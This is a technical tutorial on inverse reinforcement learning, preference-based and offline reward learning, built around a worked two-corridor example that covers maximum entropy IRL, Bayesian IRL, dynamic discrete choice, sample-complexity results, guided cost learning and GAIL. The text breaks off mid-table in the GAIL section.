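# Inferring Rewards from Behaviour and Feedback: Inverse Reinforcement Learning, Preference-Based Learning and Offline Reward Learning

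## What does it mean to infer a reward from data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A rule called a reward function gives a number to each step the agent takes. This rule is easy to write for chess. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Reward functions for most tasks are harder to write. Nobody has a formula for good driving, for example, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function if the robot has only camera images to work from.

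People can often do these things themselves, though, or at least tell which of two attempts went better. So researchers try to infer the reward function from people's behaviour and judgments, and then train an agent on it. Inferring it from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and inferring it from such comparisons is called preference-based learning. Offline reward learning means doing either from a fixed dataset, with no chance to act in the environment.

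### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). A very small example, the two-corridor problem, shows its parts. An agent starts at a junction J. Going left gives a reward of 0 and leads to corridor L. Going right gives a reward of 1 and leads to corridor R. Leaving either corridor ends the trip, with a reward of 2 from L and 0 from R.

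An MDP has a set of states, here J, L, R and an end state, and a set of actions, here "left" and "right" at the junction and only "leave" in a corridor. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the example these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but an MDP can also describe a slippery floor that sends the agent down the wrong corridor one time in ten. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The reward function r(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.

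The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, scales down rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 one step ahead counts as 1.8. The two-corridor problem has no discounting (γ = 1), which works because every trip ends after two steps. Problems that run forever usually need γ below 1, or the sum of rewards can grow without limit.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it:

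G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Going left therefore has a return of 0 + 2 = 2, and going right has a return of 1 + 0 = 1.

Two further functions do most of the work in the theory. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define the value Vπ(s) as the expected return from state s onward under policy π, and the action value Qπ(s, a) as the expected return from taking action a in state s first and following π after that. The Bellman equation links them:

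Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

V and Q written without the π are the values under the best possible policy, so V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) available in s. In the example, we can work backwards from the exits. V(L) is 2 and V(R) is 0, so Q(J, left) = 0 + 2 = 2, Q(J, right) = 1 + 0 = 1, and V(J) = 2. The best policy goes left, even though the only payment at the junction is for going right. An observer who looked only at single steps would wrongly conclude that a person going left dislikes being paid.

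### From behaviour back to reward

In the forward problem, the reward function is known and the task is to find good behaviour. Standard algorithms do this by solving the Bellman equation, exactly or approximately. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function someone was acting on from what they did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the usual data for this problem as a list of triples, each containing a state, an action and the next state, but no reward.

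*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem to machine learning. Economists had studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Labour economists, for example, use the job offers workers accept to try to infer what those workers value in a job, and health economists use the treatments physicians choose to try to infer how physicians weigh risk against benefit. Preference-based learning also infers a reward from data, but it uses people's judgements instead of their actions.

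Although the best achievable values in the forward problem are unique, the inverse problem generally has no unique answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Why not just copy the actions?

An agent can learn to imitate a demonstrator without a reward function if one trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This often works, and Gammelli and colleagues count its simplicity among its main attractions, but problems arise when conditions change.

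Suppose a demonstrator in the two-corridor problem always goes left. A builder then swaps the corridors, so that left leads to R and right leads to L, but leaves the rewards unchanged. Going right is now worth 1 + 2 = 3 and going left is worth 0. An agent that copied the demonstrator's habit keeps going left and collects 0, while an agent with the correct reward function can recalculate and go right.

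A copied policy contains no instruction for states the demonstrator never reached, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) illustrates how it can behave meaninglessly in a new environment. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs after training. A policy from an imitation method failed completely, but an agent given a reward function learned by a different method developed a new crawling gait. The comparison slightly favoured the second agent, because only it got to practise with the damaged body, but having a reward function is what made that practice possible.

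Economists argue for inferring preferences because they help predict how people would respond to a new policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone is almost no help in predicting the effect of a lower one. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what Danish car owners care about, and then computed how they would respond to other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions are reliable only if the estimated preferences are accurate.

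That condition applies everywhere. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that a reward can "in principle" transfer to an environment with different transition probabilities. The qualification matters because a wrong reward function that happens to reproduce the old behaviour can fail after the builder's visit just as badly as a copied habit.

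The other reason to infer a reward is to understand the agent. From the start, Ng and Russell proposed inferring rewards to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. People may do something similar in everyday life. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) treats their guesses about each other's goals as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and proposes using the same tools to probe what language models have learned to pursue. A reward function inside a large neural network predicts well but does little to help people understand the agent. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model write the inferred reward function as code, which a person can read and check.

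### Softmax choice

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function relates to what they do or answer. The obvious model, that people always choose the best option, is too strict because people in the same situation act differently, and sometimes even the same person does. Under the payments above, a perfect agent goes left every time, so a single recorded trip to the right would have probability zero and would permanently rule out the true reward function.

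The usual repair is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice. The person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b available in s.

The number β is the rationality parameter. At the junction the values are 2 and 1, so with β = 1 the probability of going left is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. The probability is 50% with β = 0, 88% with β = 2 and 99% with β = 5. As β grows without limit, the person's behaviour approaches that of the perfect agent. From here on, the demonstrator in the two-corridor problem has β = 1, so about 27 trips in 100 go down the worse corridor.

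In this model, the more return a mistake would lose, the less likely it is. Somebody with β = 1 who faced returns of 2 and 1.9 would choose almost at random, but with returns of 2 and −3 they would choose the higher return more than 99% of the time. This seems roughly right for people, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

There are several ways to derive the formula. In the economists' version, the person adds a private random amount to the value of each option and picks the option with the largest total. If those amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax, and more noise means a lower β. In the machine-learning version, the person maximises the return plus a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang proves that the two versions give the same policy, so it is never possible to tell from records of states and actions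 which one is true. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula a third way, by assuming that the person's choices are on average within a certain margin of the best and otherwise as random as possible.

In the noise and bonus derivations, the Q in the formula has to include the noise or bonus the person will meet later. This version is called the soft Q. Some methods use the ordinary Q instead, as if the person slipped now but expected to act perfectly afterwards. Rawat and Rust point this out for an early Bayesian method. At junction J the two Qs are equal, because the person has no further choices to make in either corridor.

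The rationality parameter β is hard to estimate because only its product with the return enters the formula. A person with β = 1 and returns of 2 and 1 behaves exactly like a person with β = 2 and returns of 1 and 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires calibrating against a known reward function, and that most work on comparisons in effect assumes β = 1. Standard practice also keeps β the same for every answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it to give less weight to answers that are more likely to reflect a bias.

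Softmax choice has long been used to describe how people choose. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions studies of betting, attention to advertisements and decisions in the brain. It also mentions a problem with irrelevant alternatives, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. If a second door is added next to the left one, leading to the same corridor L for the same payments, the formula counts three options instead of two. The share of trips through L then rises from 73% to 84%, although nothing of substance has changed. The model's predictions thus depend on how the researcher divides up the options.

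### Two distinctions

Discussions of reward learning often run together the kind of data and the learner's access to the environment. They are separate matters.

The data can be demonstrations or comparisons. Jeon and colleagues treat both as softmax choices that differ in the set of options. In a comparison the person chooses between the two trajectories on the screen, while in a demonstration they choose from every trajectory they could have produced. The two-corridor problem has only two trajectories, so the sets are the same, and a person with β = 1 who sees both trips will prefer the left one 73% of the time. With ten junctions in a row there would be 1,024 trips, and a demonstration would pick one of them all, while a comparison would still pick one of two. A demonstration can therefore carry more information. It is also riskier, because nobody observes the full set of options and the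 researcher may get it wrong. The demonstrator may not have known that corridor L existed, for example. Comparisons can cover situations that no demonstrator ever visited, though Gleave and Toyer warn that answering them takes more mental effort.

Access is interactive or offline. An interactive learner can act in the environment or ask for new data while it learns. An offline learner has a fixed dataset and nothing else. Either kind of access can go with either kind of data:

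| | Interactive | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The learner chooses the conditions in which an expert performs the task | A hospital's log of treatment decisions |
| Comparisons | The learner produces new segments (pieces of trajectories) and asks a person to judge them | A stored file of pairs that people judged last year |

Villin and colleagues' method belongs in the top left cell. The learner chooses the version of the environment in which the expert performs next, such as one with heavier objects or more friction. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed.

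Demonstrations are often recorded in advance, but learning from a recording does not make a method offline. Several of the adversarial methods that Rawat and Rust survey start from a fixed set of demonstrations, then repeatedly run the agent's own policy to see how its behaviour differs from the expert's, which requires the environment or a good simulator of it. If every recorded trip in the two-corridor problem went left, an interactive learner could send an agent right to find out where that door leads, or ask someone to compare the two trips, but an offline learner could do neither.

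## How does inverse reinforcement learning get a reward from demonstrations?

Suppose every recorded trip in the two-corridor problem goes left, and suppose the demonstrator never makes a mistake. The records then establish one fact about the payments, which is that the left trip returns at least as much as the right one:

r(J, left) + r(L, leave) ≥ r(J, right) + r(R, leave).

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced the first IRL algorithms based on this observation. They list every inequality of this kind, then pick one reward function that satisfies them all. Later methods choose the reward function differently, and most also allow for mistakes by the demonstrator. The classical versions below all assume that the learner knows the transition function and can compute good behaviour for any reward function it tries. Neural-network versions relax these assumptions for larger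 problems.

### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator's action is taken in every state, and Pₐ for the same table under some other action a. The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students, starts from the Bellman equation. The demonstrator's values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average, so P₁V must be at least as large as PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives

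(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, 2024) defines a reward as compatible with the expert's behaviour if it makes the expert's policy optimal, and the feasible reward set as the set of all compatible rewards. The term is also used more broadly, for the set of all reward functions consistent with the data under a given behavioural model. Here the model is a demonstrator who always chooses the best action.

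The set of feasible rewards is always large. It contains the zero reward, because every policy then has a return of 0 and none can do better than the demonstrator's. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number, or adding two feasible rewards, gives another feasible reward. In the two-corridor problem, a single inequality constrains four reward values, so a reward of 100 for going left and 0 for everything else is as feasible as the true reward.

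Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among the feasible rewards. They look for one that makes the demonstrator's action better than the runner-up by as much as possible, while keeping the rewards small:

maximise Σ [Q(s, a₁) − the largest other Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|, summing over states,

where a₁ is the demonstrator's action, every |R(s)| must stay below a fixed limit, and λ sets the price of a large reward. The inequalities are linear in R, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. They also gave a version for large state spaces, with the reward as a weighted sum of given quantities, and one for the case where the learner has only recorded trajectories.

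The programme can avoid the zero reward, but the reward it chooses can be strange. Suppose each of the four rewards in the two-corridor problem must lie between −2 and 2. If λ is below 1, the programme assigns 2 to each step of the left trip and −2 to each step of the right trip, although the true reward for going right at the junction is 1. If λ is above 1, all four rewards are zero again.

A more serious problem appears if the demonstrator sometimes goes right, as the one with β = 1 does. The inequality then has to hold in both directions, so the feasible set excludes the true returns of 2 and 1.

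### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought only a policy that does as well as the demonstrator's, whether or not the learner finds the right reward. They described each state by k features, chosen in advance, with values between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of features and w is the vector of unknown weights.

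The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Since the reward is linear in the features, the expected return is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations μ therefore have the same return, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are instead within a distance ε of each other, and the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε.

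The algorithm searches for such a policy as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, the learner can mix the policies it has collected by drawing one at random before each trajectory, so that the mixture's feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's.

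Suppose the only feature is 1 in corridor L and 0 elsewhere, and 73 of 100 recorded trips go left, through corridor L. The demonstrator's feature expectation is then 0.73. The search starts with a policy that always goes right, whose feature expectation is 0. A weight of 1 on the feature favours the demonstrator over this policy, and the best policy for that weight always goes left, which gives a feature expectation of 1. No weight now makes 0.73 better than both 0 and 1, so the search stops with a margin of 0. Going left on a random 73% of trips matches the demonstrator's feature expectation exactly.

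The learner has copied the demonstrator's mistakes. Its average return is 1.73, the same as the demonstrator's, although 2 was available. It has also learned very little about the reward, since the weight was 1 in the first round and 0 in the last. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge this, writing that their guarantees depend only on matching the features.

Those guarantees do at least come with numbers. To come within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

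m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's test problem was a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features and γ = 0.99. For an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and much smaller numbers may do in practice, but the ε² is discouraging because halving the permitted error quadruples the bill.

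### Maximum entropy

In larger problems many different policies have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistical physics. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's features, they take the one with the highest entropy, since any other would favour some trajectories for reasons that are not in the data. If actions have certain outcomes, the answer is

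P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where ζ is a trajectory, f(ζ) is the total of each feature along it, θ is a vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is softmax choice among whole trajectories, so the demonstrator may now make mistakes.

Fitting means choosing the θ under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ), and the slope of log Z is the average feature total that the model predicts. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

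demonstrator's average features − model's average features.

If demonstrators pass through L more often than the model predicts, the method increases the weight on L. At the best fit, the demonstrators' and the model's averages are equal, so the method still matches features, but it also produces a definite set of weights.

In the two-corridor problem θ is the gap between the returns of the left and right trips. With 73 of 100 trips going left, and starting from a gap of 0, fitting goes like this if each step adds the whole gradient to the gap:

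| Return gap | Predicted share going left | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.23 |
| 0.23 | 56% | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.13 |
| … | … | … |
| 0.99 | 73% | 0 |

Fitting ends at a gap of ln(73/27) = 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. If the learner had started from a gap of 2, the model would have predicted 88% of trips to the left, and the gradient of −0.15 would have reduced the gap. An agent trained on the fitted reward can go left every time and collect 2 per trip, more than the demonstrator's average of 1.73, because the model treats the 27 trips to the right as noise.

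This example has only two trajectories, but the number grows exponentially with the length of the task, so listing them all is infeasible in real problems. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end states, adding up exponentiated rewards to get the probability of each action in each state. They then work forwards from the start to find how often the model visits each state. Multiplying these frequencies by the features gives the model's term in the gradient. Both passes must run again whenever θ changes.

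When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 version treats chance as if it were partly the demonstrator's choice. Rawat and Rust note that this biases the model towards risk. Suppose one door leads to a certain reward of 2, and another to a coin toss between 4 and 0. The approximation in the 2008 paper weights the gamble by the average of e⁴ and e⁰, which is 27.8, and the certain reward by e² = 7.4. It therefore predicts that people take the gamble 79% of the time, even though both doors give an average reward of 2.

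Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the actions. It maximises that entropy subject to matching the features, and the reward weights come out as the multipliers attached to the matching constraints. In each state the resulting policy is the softmax choice of the previous section, and the values in it satisfy the soft Bellman equation. With β = 1 this is

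Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

summing over next states in the first line and over actions in the second. For other values of β, the second line becomes V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)). The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. Kang shows that the replacement is never below the maximum and never more than the logarithm of the number of actions above it. Kang also shows that repeated substitution shrinks any error by a factor of γ each time, so with γ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution.

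In the two-corridor problem, Q(J, left) is 2 and Q(J, right) is 1 as before, but V(J) is now log(e² + e¹) = 2.31 instead of 2. This is the sum of the average return, 1.73, and the entropy of a 73–27 split, 0.58. The soft Bellman equation gives each of the two doors above a Q of 2, so the model predicts an even split.

### A probability for every reward

All of these methods return a single answer and give no indication of how sure the learner should be of it. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, begins with a prior probability P(R) for each reward function and updates it on the recorded choices:

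P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the product runs over the recorded state–action pairs, the sum runs over the actions b available in each state, and Q is computed for the reward R. There are usually far too many reward functions to go through one by one, so the method draws samples from the updated distribution with a random walk that visits probable rewards more often.

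Suppose the learner starts by assigning probability one third to each of three possible return gaps, 0, 1 and 2, and then sees three trips go left and one go right. The probabilities become 25%, 42% and 33%, still spread across all three gaps because four trips provide little evidence. After 73 left trips out of 100, the gap of 1 has a probability above 99.9%.

That certainty applies only to the gap. The trips are equally probable under any two reward functions with the same gap, so the data can't change the odds between them, and the prior alone determines how the gap divides among the four payments. A prior can hide substantial assumptions. For example, Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's linear programme gives the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero, so anyone who used it was in effect assuming that most states give no reward.

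A learner that needs a single policy can average the sampled rewards and compute the best policy for that average. When the transition function is known, a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so this policy has the highest expected return given the learner's beliefs.

Ramachandran and Amir used the ordinary Q in the formula. Ziebart and colleagues criticise this choice using an example road map in which three routes of equal length lead from A to B. One route splits off at the first fork, and the other two share a road until a second fork. With the ordinary Q, both branches at the first fork look equally good, so the routes get probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. On the way back from B to A, the forks come in a different order, so the ordinary-Q probabilities change even though the routes are the same. This is a good reason to dislike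 the ordinary-Q probabilities. However, giving each route a third is open to the same objection as in the example of the second door to corridor L, since two of the routes may be nearly identical.

To see how the models do on real choices, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states and described each road segment by 22 features, such as its speed, number of lanes and turns. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and destination:

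| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax with the ordinary Q | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum margin model is a later refinement of Ng and Russell's approach. Maximum entropy was best on every measure, but its lead over the ordinary Q was small, and a rule that uses no information about drivers' preferences matched 72% of the distance. Maximum entropy matched 79% of the distance and came close to the whole route on only about half of the trips, so Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they describe it as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths.

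The fitted weights can be expressed in seconds of driving. The drivers behaved as if each additional road segment added 1.4 seconds to the trip, which made routes with many short streets less attractive.

### The economists' version

Economists had been fitting the same model for two decades. In 1987 Rust published a study of when a bus company replaces its engines. A new engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to run and may break down. The records show the manager's decisions but not how he weighed these costs. Rust assumed that the manager maximises the discounted sum of r(s, a) plus a private random shock for each action.

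Kang proves that such shocks lead to the same behaviour as an entropy bonus by comparing their effects on the Bellman equation. If independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero are added to the values Q(s, a), the average of the largest total is log Σ exp Q(s, a), and each action has the largest total with its softmax probability. If there are no shocks and the person instead chooses probabilities p to maximise Σ p(a) Q(s, a) plus the entropy of p, the best p is also softmax, and the maximum is also log Σ exp Q(s, a). Both problems therefore lead to the same soft Bellman equation. This equation has only one solution, so the Q values and choice probabilities are identical in every state.

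In the economists' version, the entropy at the junction is the average size of the shock for the door a person chooses. Somebody who goes right has usually had an especially favourable shock for the right-hand door. The average shock for a chosen action is −log π(a | s), which is 1.31 for people who go right and 0.31 for people who go left. Weighting these by 27% and 73% gives the entropy, 0.58. The two readings disagree about whether the trips to the right were mistakes. For the economist they were not, because the private shock made up for the lower payment. Rawat and Rust also find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy.

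Rust estimated the model with what economists call the nested fixed point algorithm. An outer loop proposes reward parameters. For each proposal, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation and converts the Q values into choice probabilities. The outer loop then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices more probable. This is close to what maximum entropy IRL does with its backward pass, and both methods must solve a complete planning problem for every reward they try. A problem with six variables and ten grid points for each has a million states. Policy iteration, Rust's preferred method for the inner loop, solves a system with one equation per state at every step. Rawat and Rust estimate that this takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, or about 10¹⁸ here, unless the problem has special structure.

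Hotz and Miller found a way around the inner loop in 1993. In the softmax formula, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, so with β = 1

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

The learner can estimate the probabilities on the left by counting. In the two-corridor problem, it can compute ln(73/27) = 0.99 from the records without search or planning.

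The second step is to recover r from Q. The log ratios determine only differences in Q, so economists assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, such as the price of a new engine. Kang shows that the soft Bellman equation for these known actions then becomes an ordinary linear equation in V. Solving it once gives every V, then every Q, and then r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). If the learner knows every payment in the example except the one for going left, then Q(J, right) = 1 and Q(J, left) = 1.99. Subtracting the 2 available in corridor L gives an estimate of −0.01 for the unknown payment, which is actually 0. A wrong assumption about the known actions would give the wrong reward but fit the recorded trips just as well.

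The two-step method takes less computing time but needs more data. If a state appears three times in the records with the same action each time, the estimated log ratio is infinite. Researchers therefore have to smooth the frequencies across similar states, and errors in the smoothing carry over into the reward. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced these errors by using the estimated reward to recompute the choice probabilities and then estimating the reward again. Rawat and Rust report that if these rounds converge, they reach the nested algorithm's estimate with less computation. Kang points out that both Rust's method and Hotz and Miller's require knowing or estimating the transition function, which is hard when states have many dimensions.

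### How many demonstrations are enough?

With 100 trips, 73 of them to the left, the estimated gap of 0.99 has a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27) = 0.23, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. The learner can be confident that left is better, but the size of the gap is still uncertain. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trips, so 10,000 trips would give a standard error of 0.02.

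Standard statistical theory predicts this 1/n rate for very large samples. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that a form of maximum causal entropy IRL achieves it with finite samples, once n passes a threshold. The theorem covers rewards that are linear in d features, and the state and action spaces may be infinite. It bounds the squared error in the weights and the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the learned policy's trajectories fit the demonstrator's than those of the best reward in the class. Making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many demonstrations, compared with a hundred times as many under earlier guarantees for the corresponding loss, which shrank only as 1/√n.

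When the demonstrator follows the softmax model and the environment has no random transitions, both errors grow in proportion to d/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound on the error in the weights, which shows that no method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors in this setting, even if it is given the approximate location of the true weights. The theorem still holds when the demonstrator does not fit the model, but the learner then approaches the best-fitting reward in the class, which may not be a good one.

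The squared error in this theorem gives more weight to differences in reward that have a large effect on behaviour. The weighting matters most for very competent demonstrators, who are easy to copy but whose choices reveal very little about how much worse the alternatives are. If the true gap were 5, 99.3% of trips would go left, and the standard error from 100 trips would be about 1.2, five times as large as before. About half the time, all 100 trips would go left and the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

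Copying the actions directly can need as little data as IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues with the same d/n rate for imitating a policy that has a simple form in d features. IRL has the advantage when a simple reward leads to complicated behaviour. For example, a driver in Pittsburgh may care about only a few things but turn differently at every junction.

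Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that maximising the likelihood and matching the features coincide with unlimited data, or when every action has a certain outcome. Rawat and Rust treat them as two descriptions of one procedure. The two can differ when transitions are random and demonstrations are limited, because feature matching also fits the demonstrators' luck. If they happened to slip on the floor more often than usual during the recordings, their average features include the additional slips, and feature matching adjusts the reward to account for them. Maximum likelihood avoids this because it uses only the actions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect it to need fewer demonstrations. But with random transitions its objective can have several peaks, and a search may stop at the wrong one. Whether any algorithm can both run fast and need as few demonstrations as possible remains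 an open problem, even for small tables of states.

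## How is inverse reinforcement learning carried out on large problems?

The classical methods solve a new planning problem for every reward function they try. Each round of planning is quick in the two-corridor problem, but a map of the world's roads has hundreds of millions of segments and turns, and a computer cannot complete even one round on it without special techniques. For a robot arm, these methods cannot plan at all, because nobody has a transition function for a gripper pushing a plate into a rack.

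Several methods get around this, but not all of them produce a reward function. Some return only a policy, and one popular method can return something that looks like a reward function but fails when the environment changes.

### Behaviour cloning

The least demanding way to avoid the planning problem is behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. It produces a policy without needing a transition function or practice in the environment.

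However, errors in behaviour cloning build up. Suppose a cloned driver slips once in every thousand steps on average and never recovers, because no demonstration shows how to. It spends an average of about 5 steps off course on a 100-step task and about 19 on a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) gives this as the reason behaviour cloning tends to need a lot of data. Methods that judge whole trajectories suffer less from this problem, because a trajectory that ends off the road scores badly even if most of its steps were good.

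### Guided cost learning

Maximum entropy IRL needs the planning step because of one quantity, Z, the sum of exp(return) over every possible trajectory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from trajectories that the robot actually performs. They write the method in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, it maximises

(1/N) Σ R(τᵢ) − log [ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ) ],

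where R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under the current reward network, the first sum runs over N demonstrations, and the second runs over M trajectories sampled from the robot's current policy. The policy produces τⱼ with probability q(τⱼ), and dividing by this probability stops frequent trajectories from counting too much. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

The estimate of Z depends heavily on which policy generates the samples. In the two-corridor problem with returns of 2 and 1, Z is e² + e¹ = 10.1. A policy that goes left 1% of the time estimates Z correctly on average, but 60% of batches of 50 trips contain no left trip, and the estimate from those batches is 2.7. A policy that goes left 73% of the time, as softmax choice does, gives exp(R)/q = 10.1 for every trip. The best policy to sample from is therefore the one that the current reward would produce, which the learner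 was already trying to find.

So the method improves the reward and the policy together. The robot performs a few trajectories, the learner adjusts the reward network and then updates the policy slightly towards higher reward, and the robot tries again. The learner never has to solve a planning problem fully before it changes the reward.

Finn and colleagues tested this on a real robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by moving its arm. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a dish rack. When they tried writing a cost function for this by hand, the robot cracked a plate. Their method succeeded every time, while an earlier method that never updates its sampling policy always failed. In the other task, the robot had to find a cup with a camera and pour almonds into it. It succeeded in 84.7% of attempts, against 10% with the earlier method.

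Guided cost learning returns both a reward and a policy, and the pouring task shows that the two can differ in quality. The 84.7% success rate is for the policy that the robot learned alongside the reward, with the cup already in its new position. When Finn and colleagues kept the reward and trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34%. They suggest that the reward explains the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. This is sensible engineering, but the main reason for inferring a reward is to train new policies on it.

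### GAIL

Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward can be any function, running IRL and then training an agent on the learned reward with an entropy bonus gives a policy that visits every state–action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does. If the goal is only to imitate, one can therefore match those frequencies directly, without learning a reward.

Exact matching is a bad idea with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every state that happens to be missing from the recordings. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a softer comparison borrowed from image generation. A classifier D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The classifier and the policy π pull in opposite directions on

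E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ is its weight, which was zero in all but one of their tasks. (Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round, which changes nothing.) Training repeats two steps:

1. Run the policy, and adjust the classifier to raise this quantity.
2. Adjust the policy to lower it, by using −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward.

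The best classifier has a simple formula. If the demonstrator visits a pair with frequency d_demo and the learner with frequency d_π, then D = d_demo / (d_demo + d_π). For a demonstrator who goes left 73% of the time, this gives the following scores at the junction:

| Learner's share going left | D for left | D for right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
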